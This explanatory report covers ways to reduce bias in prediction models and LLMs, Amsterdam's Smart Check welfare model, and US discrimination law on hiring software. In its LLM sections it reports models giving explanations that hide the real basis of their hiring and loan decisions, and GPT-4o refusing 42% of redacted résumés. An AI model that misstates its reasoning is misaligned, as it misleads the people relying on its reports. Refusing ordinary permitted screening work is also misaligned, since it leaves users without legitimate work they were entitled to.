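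Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on data about incomes, COMPAS defendants, law graduates and Dutch workers. Almost every technique they compared could remove much or all of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger for the Dutch data. Their method generally matched or beat the others. It also doesn't require information about a person's group after training, although the models in the experiments did have that information.

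### Training against an adversary

In adversarial debiasing, the developer trains two models together. The first predicts the outcome, and the second, called the adversary, predicts each person's group from the first model's predictions. Training penalizes the first model when the adversary is accurate, so the first model learns to make predictions that contain less information about group membership.

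Adversarial debiasing, which hides people's group from an adversary, can make predictions more equal across groups but error rates less equal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, applied it to a standard task, predicting who earns more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in the share predicted to have high incomes fell from 18.1 to 4.8 percentage points, and accuracy fell by less than one point. But among people who actually had high incomes, the gap in the share the model correctly identified grew from 9.6 to 21.8 points. The study reports only the sizes of the gaps, not which group they favor.

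### Changing the decisions at random

A lender that bought its model from a vendor may be unable to retrain it. Hardt, Price and Srebro's paper on equalized odds includes a method for this situation that needs only the model's flags and each person's group. The lender randomly removes some flags and adds others, with different probabilities for each group.

In the lending example, group A's flags can stay as they are. For group B, let *k* be the probability of keeping a flag and *u* the probability of flagging someone whom the model did not flag. The model flags 80% of group B's defaulters and 5% of its reliable borrowers. To match group A's rates of 80% and 20%, the lender needs:

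0.80*k* + 0.20*u* = 0.80

0.05*k* + 0.95*u* = 0.20

Hardt and colleagues show how to find the probabilities that equalize the odds at the lowest cost. Given the lender's costs, these are *k* = 0.96 and *u* = 0.16, the same values used earlier to equalize this model's error rates. They raise false positives in group B from 4 to 16 and lower accuracy across both groups from 86% to 80%.

If the lender has risk scores as well as flags, it can set a different threshold for each group, which reduces the need for random decisions. Equal opportunity, the weaker condition, requires no randomness. The lender can also accept a small gap between the groups. With a 5-point gap in false positive rates, it wrongly flags 12 people in group B instead of 16.

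### The levelling-down objection

This adjustment denies loans to reliable borrowers in group B without helping anyone in group A, so the groups become equal only because the better-off group does worse. Philosophers call this levelling down. A wrongly refused borrower in group A seems to gain nothing when more people in group B are wrongly refused too.

The problem extends beyond this example. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that requiring exactly equal error rates limits every group to rates that the model can achieve in all of them. All groups but one can therefore receive less accurate decisions than the model could have given them.

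Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly by its effect on incentives. Without the rule, poor predictions about group A mostly hurt that group's reliable borrowers. The rule makes the lender lose money too, and in the example its profit drops from $60,000 to $48,000. The lender would therefore gain from spending up to $12,000 on information that let it predict group A as accurately as group B, and group A would also benefit. This argument works only if such information exists and costs less than the profit at stake. Until the lender finds it, the rule still does nothing for group A.

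The lender could level up instead by canceling three quarters of group A's flags at random. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 5%, the same as group B's, which is enough for equal opportunity but not for equalized odds. On average, the lender would approve another 7.5 reliable borrowers and another 30 people who go on to default. The lender would be $112,500 worse off, and the defaulters would have debts they couldn't pay. Without better information, leveling up is far more expensive than leveling down, so a method that minimizes the lender's costs will not lead to it.

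### Comparing the methods

For years, researchers published new methods that seemed to beat simply adjusting a model's decisions after training. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, found that such adjustments sometimes produced more errors than their own method for a similar gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of these comparisons were unfair because researchers usually required the adjustments to achieve exact equality but let rival methods leave a small gap, and because they often started from models of different quality.

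To compare models on equal terms, they invented a procedure called unprocessing. It takes a model already adjusted for fairness and resets each group's threshold to the one that gives the highest accuracy, which shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then took the model with the best underlying scores, set new thresholds for each group, and varied how large a gap between groups they allowed.

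In one study, researchers trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, to predict outcomes such as income and employment. At every level of fairness, setting separate decision thresholds for each group on a single model matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. One of the methods that constrained training took about ten times as long as ordinary training and did no better. These results agree with a theorem by Hardt and colleagues that if a model's scores are near-optimal, adjusting its decisions after training is a near-optimal way to equalize error rates.

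Their result covers equalized odds on tabular data, and they did not test images or text. Group thresholds also require the user to know each person's group and to treat people with the same score differently. Methods that act earlier are still useful to a lender that can't do this for legal or practical reasons.

The April 2026 study by Li and colleagues compared eight traditional methods of reducing bias on six tasks. Results for four methods on two tasks show how much the choice of method matters. The flagging gap is the difference between men and women in the share who get the favorable prediction. The error gap is the average of the differences between men and women in true positive and false positive rates. Both gaps are in percentage points, and the study does not report which group they favor.

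| Method | Income: accuracy | Income: flagging gap | Income: error gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: flagging gap | COMPAS: error gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 84.9% | 18.1 | 8.6 | 64.6% | 28.4 | 25.9 |
| Changing correlations in the training data | 84.5% | 13.3 | 3.7 | 65.1% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 84.1% | 4.8 | 11.7 | 65.0% | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| Equalizing error rates afterward | 82.6% | 10.5 | 2.6 | 60.9% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
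| Changing decisions near the threshold | 77.6% | 3.6 | 11.8 | 64.7% | 5.7 | 4.6 |

No method was best in every case. Adversarial debiasing narrowed one gap in the income data but widened both gaps in the COMPAS data. Equalizing error rates produced the smallest gap in error rates on both tasks, but lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The COMPAS results deserve less weight because the ProPublica files have known faults, which is why Cruz and Hardt excluded those files.

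The study mainly tested whether LLMs could outperform traditional methods. The researchers turned each person's record into a sentence and asked a model, mostly GPT-4o-mini, for a prediction. They tried to reduce bias by choosing the prompt's 16 worked examples in different ways, such as taking equal numbers from each group. The traditional methods were 11% more accurate in relative terms, and their flagging gaps between groups were about half as large. Stronger models, including GPT-5, did not change the overall result on the two tasks where the team tried them, though later models might.

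Earlier studies had reported better results for LLMs. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to test sets that, unlike real populations, contained equal numbers of people from each group with each outcome. When they replaced a balanced test set with a random sample, the average flagging gap more than doubled. Training an LLM on all the records, instead of showing it 16, removed most of the difference between it and the traditional methods but gave it no statistically significant advantage in fairness.

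### When accuracy falls

A fairness constraint can't improve on the most accurate possible model for the same data, since the developer could have chosen the constrained model without the constraint. The loss of accuracy depends on how far apart the base rates are and on which definition of fairness the developer enforces. In the lending example, with base rates 30 points apart, the most accurate way to equalize the odds lowered accuracy by 6 points, and the most accurate way to achieve demographic parity lowered it by 9. In Li's credit data, the original gap between men and women was only 2 points, and the eight methods lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points.

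Reducing bias can also raise accuracy when it repairs a fault in the original model. The New York model lacked outcomes for jailed defendants, and one of the ordinary models in Anthis and Veitch's experiments had learned from wrongly recorded outcomes. Sometimes a fairness method trains a better model. On three of Cruz and Hardt's five main census tasks, the most accurate underlying scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, perhaps partly because these methods use more computing time.

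To show that bias can be reduced without losing accuracy, researchers therefore need to compare the fairer model with the best model built without fairness constraints, using outcome data that everyone has reason to trust. Otherwise, the fairer model may match the original's accuracy only because the original was poor.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to put these ideas into practice with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The city gave journalists unusual access to the system. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out their analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which also ran in MIT Technology Review, tells the story of the project.

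Investigators can demand an applicant's bank statements or visit their home, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city hoped to use Smart Check to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Officials had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

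The city decided that each group should have the same share of people wrongly flagged, counting everyone in the group. This is not the same as the false positive rate. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model show how much depended on the choice:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
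| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures favor Dutch applicants and the last favors non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that officials considered about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, so the definitions were bound to conflict. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

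The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among applicants worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other applicants. This matches the lending example, where group A's defaulters count for less and its reliable borrowers for more. In tests on earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged the two nationality groups at almost the same rate, and the city's internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

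The correction substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew too, though the city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to groups such as migrant women. A council that represented welfare recipients opposed the project altogether, writing that an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

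In 2023 the city ran almost 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, because the model was trained on cases in which more than half of applicants were worth investigating. Raising the threshold could have fixed this. The cause of the reversed bias is less clear. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, and chance may also have played a part, since the pilot was small. If 160 people were wrongly flagged, for example, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men. With equal numbers of men and women and no bias,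 a gap at least that large would appear more than a fifth of the time. Neither account includes a test of statistical significance.

The two accounts also disagree about the design of the pilot. According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. In either case, people made the final decisions. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, says that an enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application needed investigation.

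The project's staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said that such a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

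## How can bias be reduced in large language models?

A lender can correct a risk model by adjusting its scores or thresholds, but a large language model often gives its user only a written answer. The model's developer can change the text it learns from or train it further. Anyone with a copy of the model can also alter its internal calculations as it runs. An employer that can reach the model only over the internet has fewer options, such as changing the instructions, hiding details like names, or checking the answers.

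### Changing the training

LLMs first learn by predicting words in large amounts of text, so they pick up its associations. A developer could rebalance that text, for example by adding a copy of each sentence about a male engineer that makes the engineer a woman. Removing hateful pages would do less, because ordinary text also links nursing with women. To measure the effect, the developer would have to train one model on the original text and another on the rebalanced text, then give both the same bias tests. Few researchers can afford this. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) consider even smaller-scale retraining on extra data increasingly impractical.

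Most work therefore concerns later training, in which developers show the model examples of good answers or reward answers that people prefer or that follow written principles. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, trained models on questions that invite prejudiced answers, such as whether men or women are lazier. GPT-4o-mini declined to choose when asked this directly, but chose men when the question followed a sentence about how both sexes are portrayed. After training on both plain and reworded questions, the share of safe answers rose from 54.7% to over 88.9%. Putting a few examples in the prompt instead gave inconsistent results. The test used the same kinds of rewording as the training, so it may overstate how well the models would handle other kinds.

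Training against one bias can affect others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), training three small models against gender bias also made them more accurate on bias questions about other traits. The average gains were 14.5%, 7.6% and 3.7%, though accuracy may have fallen on some kinds of question. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found an unwanted side effect of later training in stories that models wrote about invented workers. Each stage made the stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the first stage increased variety by only 0.27 standard deviations, and the next two had no significant effect.

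### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In simple correspondence audits, this had removed nearly all measurable bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still works in conditions closer to real hiring. They took more than 100 real résumés of information technology workers, added names and pronouns that signaled a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. Two of the four explicitly prohibited favoring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them.

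With little else in the prompt, the gaps were small. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, all seven models favored Black candidates over white ones. The racial gap averaged 6.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.9 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The gender gaps were smaller and favored women.

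Other changes to the prompt had effects an employer could hardly have predicted. When three commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap shrank to between 0 and 4 points. It grew to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction that passes one audit may therefore fail after someone edits the job advertisement. The tests were simpler than real hiring, since they covered one occupation and left out detailed job descriptions.

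Later studies also found instructions unreliable. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues had five models score 60 Japanese résumés from 1 to 10, under 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference, though in Llama 3.3 the gap grew. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo tested older models, including GPT-4. Neither a statement about diversity and fairness nor a request for reasons reliably reduced the gender gaps, and asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

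Removing the name worked much better in the Japanese study, where it eliminated nearly all of the gap. But GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because the redaction set off its safety filter. Other details can still reveal a candidate's group. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, Mistral Small accepted candidates from two historically Black colleges 7.6 percentage points more often than candidates from Georgetown and Emory, two mostly white universities.

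### Editing the model's activations

As an LLM processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, known as activations. One can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, so text that expresses the concept more strongly lies further along it. Karvonen and Marks found the directions that track race and gender and neutralized them. For race, the procedure was:

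1. Run the model on invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, in versions that describe white people and versions that describe Black people. At each layer, average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Measure how far along *u* each group's average lies, and call the midpoint *b*.
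4. While the model screens real résumés, move every activation *v* to the midpoint along *u*, leaving the rest of it unchanged:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* · *u* is how far *v* lies along *u*. Suppose the white average is at 6 and the Black average at 2, so the midpoint is 4. The formula moves an activation at 5.5 and one at 2.5 to 4. The researchers did the same for gender, and applied both corrections at every layer and every word. A cruder version, which set the position to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

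The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers tested it on four open models. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, which stayed in the prompt throughout. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

| Model | Racial gap, simple prompt | Racial gap with Meta's description | Racial gap with description and editing | MMLU before and after editing |
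| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5, favors Black | 2.1, favors Black | 0.5, favors white | 75.7%, 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.7, favors white | 10.3, favors Black | 0.2, favors Black | 73.2%, 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5, favors Black | 3.8, favors Black | 0.5, favors Black | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9, favors Black | 11.6, favors Black | 0.6, favors white | 79.9%, 79.8% |

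Editing brought the average race and gender gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, including a selective hiring round at General Motors. It also reduced the gap between colleges, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college. Single instructions sometimes left more bias than editing did. With one, Gemma-3 12B still accepted women 5.4 points more often than men. Editing had a negligible effect on the general performance of two models but lowered Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7 points.

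The averages also don't show which groups gained or lost. In Mistral Small, editing cut the acceptance rate for Black candidates from 46% to 33% and left the rate for white candidates almost unchanged. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised the rate for Black candidates from 59% to 67% and the rate for white candidates from 48% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap in Gemma did not require raising both rates. An employer would have to check whether the edited model still accepts a sensible number of candidates.

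Lin and colleagues intervene only at the model's last layer. They first look for words that lead the model to guess a person's group, such as "nurturing" for gender. They then calculate which numbers in the activations contribute most to these guesses, and set those numbers to a constant. They report less bias with little loss of performance on StereoSet, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to others. Like results from word-association tests, this result doesn't establish that the model would treat job applicants equally.

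### Checking the output

An employer may not be able to detect a model's bias by reading its explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of models that had shown significant bias and found no mention of race or gender. They looked especially closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group. In one case, the model accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker". It criticized the résumé's format and the lack of private-sector experience both times, but treated these as decisive only when it rejected Baker.

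Changing one detail and comparing the decisions is a better check. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this for seven models that screened job, loan and university applications. An LLM suggested traits that might matter and wrote versions of each application with and without them. The researchers then looked for traits that changed decisions but that the models seldom gave as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts too high in one and acceptable in the other.

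### Overcorrection

Most of these gaps favor the groups that anti-bias work usually tries to protect. Arcuschin's hiring tests detected 11 gender gaps, all favoring women, and 11 racial gaps, all favoring Black candidates, though several of these were the same bias in the same model, detected by different tests. In their audits, Gao and colleagues also found that gaps had reversed between older and newer models.

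One explanation is that later training overcorrects. If it penalizes answers that disadvantage women or Black people more heavily than those that disadvantage men or white people, a model can learn to favor women and Black people. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so a model that simply imitated Japanese hiring would be unlikely to favor them. Diversity language in the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the gaps persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted it from Meta's description.

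Other evidence suggests that any overcorrection is patchy. The models in Gerszberg's study were more likely to hire women, but most offered women lower pay. Perhaps developers corrected the decisions they tested and missed others. Researchers could test for overcorrection directly by giving the same paired résumés to one model before and after each stage of its training. None of these hiring studies did that, so overcorrection is plausible but unproven.

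The usual standard in hiring requires equal treatment, and rejecting either a man or a woman because of their sex is disparate treatment. A reversed gap therefore fails that standard, although some people may welcome it as compensation for discrimination elsewhere. An employer that wants to help a disadvantaged group can decide openly how to do it, but a hidden preference that grows when someone pastes in a company description does not reflect anyone's decision about who needs help.

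*Acmite* (2026), a paper on another debiasing method, gives an example of the difference. The model had to continue a story about a man and a woman who had tied at every stage of a job interview. Before debiasing, it wrote that the woman was more creative and got the job. After debiasing, it wrote that the committee held another round on problem-solving.

### When groups should be treated differently

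Equal treatment is appropriate when choosing between equally qualified applicants, but not for every question. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The store could refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. A model that answers as if the two were equivalent gets the law wrong.

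Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half the questions require distinguishing between groups and half require treating them the same. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 95% on two popular bias tests but rarely above 75% on the new measures. The team also reviewed 37 earlier tests, 32 of which rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

The team then gave three models four common debiasing instructions, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Performance on the questions that call for a distinction fell in nearly every case. Some of the new errors were factual. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was.

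Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, measured the effect in ten newer and older models, using Wang's questions about affirmative action. One question asks whether there should be an effort to raise the number of Black Americans, white Americans or neither among college teachers. The answer key says Black Americans, because they are underrepresented in that job. For some lower-paid jobs in which neither group is underrepresented, it says neither. In self-debiasing, the researchers asked the model to answer again, usually with an instruction to avoid bias. They also tried a two-stage prompt, which first asks whether group membership matters and then asks for the answer. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna were:

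| Prompt | Correct when the key favors one group | Correct when the key says neither | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 76.8% | 44% | 60.4% |
| Self-debiasing (average of three prompts) | 24.8% | 91% | 57.7% |
| Two-stage prompt | 89.7% | 14% | 51.9% |

Self-debiasing lowered the score in the first column for all ten models, from an average of 57% to 41%. It mostly made GPT-5.6 Luna answer "neither" more often, while the two-stage prompt made it do so less often. Neither prompt made the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Wang's team found a similar trade-off with prompts that encouraged attention to group differences.

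The answer key for affirmative action also depends on values, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who opposes affirmative action could see the fall from 76.8% to 24.8% as an improvement, but the errors on factual questions are harder to defend.

*DART* (2026) cites a survey's observation that most debiasing methods assume less differential treatment is better, and proposes extra training for models that need to recognize group differences. Editing activations could have the same side effect as debiasing prompts, because it suppresses information about race and gender even when that information is relevant. Karvonen and Marks's tests of general performance were not designed to detect this. An employer could limit the risk by using the edited model only to screen résumés. In a general chatbot, the same edit might lead to worse answers to questions such as whether the US military draft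 applies to women.

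## What does discrimination law require?

Discrimination law can forbid the changes an employer makes to correct bias in its hiring software. Legislators wrote most of this law before machine learning, and it only loosely matches the mathematical definitions of fairness.

| Fairness idea | Treatment in US employment law |
| --- | --- |
| Unawareness | Employers may not base a decision on a protected trait, but ignoring the trait doesn't protect them from disparate impact claims |
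| Demographic parity | Not required, though a large gap in selection rates can start a disparate impact claim |
| Equalized odds | Not required |
| Calibration and predictive parity | Not required, though evidence that scores predict job performance helps an employer justify a gap |
| Fairness across subgroups | Some courts accept claims on behalf of a combination such as Black women |

The law can forbid the use of a prediction even when it is accurate. In the 1970s, the Los Angeles water department made female employees pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that this was sex discrimination, since many women do not outlive the average man. The European Union's highest court ruled similarly on insurance premiums in 2011. Criminal courts have had more freedom to use predictions based on sex. Wisconsin's Supreme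 Court accepted in 2016 that COMPAS could take a defendant's sex into account, because doing so made the scores more accurate.

### The steps of a disparate impact claim

American courts first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that the requirements measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. Courts have also applied it under housing and credit laws.

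A claim under Title VII has up to three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision process, the court can treat the whole process as one practice.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would also serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

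Suppose a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 70%. The employer defends it with a study showing that people with higher scores do better at the job. An expert for the applicant who is suing then retrains the model without an input that records gaps in employment. The new model recommends 58% and 49%, a ratio of 84%, and the people it recommends do just as well at the job. If the employer refuses to switch models, it should lose the case.

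Real cases are harder because the alternative may perform slightly worse, and Title VII does not specify how much performance an employer must give up. The applicant also needs access to the model and its training data, which the vendor holds. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that companies should have to search for alternatives themselves. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but have different gaps between groups, so a search will often find a less discriminatory one. The redesigned health-care algorithm is a favorable example, since changing what it predicted removed most of the bias.

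### When a correction is itself discrimination

A lender or employer that sets a lower threshold for one race treats two people with the same score differently because of race, which is disparate treatment. In the 1980s, government employment offices ranked some job-test takers only against others of their own race. Congress responded in 1991 by explicitly forbidding employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

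American discrimination law excludes some of the most effective techniques for reducing bias. Setting a different threshold for each group matched or beat every other method in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, but an American employer can't safely do this for race or sex. Flipping decisions at random with different probabilities for each group carries the same legal risk, as does subtracting a racial gap from each Black applicant's inputs. A government body such as a bail court also has to satisfy the Constitution, under which judges rarely accept racial classifications.

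Using race during training and then scoring everyone by the same rule is easier to defend, but the law is unsettled. The closest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate impact case. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. By analogy, a developer who chooses a better target or better inputs before scoring anyone has a stronger legal position than one who changes the results afterward. Reweighing falls between the two because it uses each person's race, but only in past records.

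### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. According to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, it also pushed agencies to ask courts to lift court orders won in disparate impact cases. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its offices that September to close all investigations of disparate impact charges within about two weeks.

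A president can't repeal a statute, so the effect depends on who else can sue. Workers can bring their own cases under Title VII, but only the government could enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed those rules for the organizations it funds, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). These organizations include police departments and courts, so a defendant can now use this federal route to challenge a risk tool only if the discrimination was intentional. Several other departments have done the same. Under their new rules, investigators can still use unequal outcomes as evidence of intent, according to the National Law Review.

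The government has since challenged Title VII's provisions too. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that they are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied, particularly by the EEOC. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will hire by race to avoid them. On its reading, as the Justice Department summarizes it, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, while the applicant must prove that the practice directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative.

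That is a much harder test for applicants than the one the text of Title VII sets. The statute requires the employer to prove business necessity, and it makes the alternative a second way for applicants to win, not an extra requirement. The Supreme Court had moved much of the burden to workers in 1989, and Congress passed the 1991 amendment partly to move it back. The worry about quotas has some basis, since a gap in selection rates is enough to make an employer justify its test. But an employer can't lawfully close the gap by adjusting scores, so the law mainly encourages it to validate its test or find a better one.

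The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Justice Scalia predicted in *Ricci* that the courts would eventually have to resolve the conflict between disparate impact and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, but the Supreme Court has not yet done so. For now, Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, advises that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII's disparate impact provisions. It also points out that withdrawing the EEOC's guidelines would deprive employers of the defense that they had validated a test as the guidelines describe.

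### The Workday case

The most important private case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. The EEOC had supported Mobley on this issue before the executive order.

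In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, in which people who join sue together. Workday had objected that the applicants sought different jobs from different employers. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin found the applicants had adequately alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen them. The group could include millions of people.

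Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken this view. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court sides with Workday, the largest part of the case could fail.

Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 dealt with claims that the plaintiffs had added. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe four results:

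- Claims under California law can proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. This could apply even to applicants who live elsewhere.
- One plaintiff can pursue a disability claim based on proxies. She alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and reject people for it.
- Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.
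- Lin also struck out a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far assume the allegations are true and address whether the alleged conduct would break the law. If the agency theory survives, vendors will have a reason to test their own products, and they have more data and expertise for this than most of their customers.

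### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year, to publish a summary and to notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants.

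Comparing scores can show no disparity even when men and women are interviewed at very different rates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio for scores is 100%. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 are men and 20 are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 25%.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. It does not cover age or disability, two of the grounds in the Workday case, and it does not require evidence that the tool predicts job performance. It also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide gaps in individual jobs.

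Few employers publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that it isn't covered. Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases.

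### State rules

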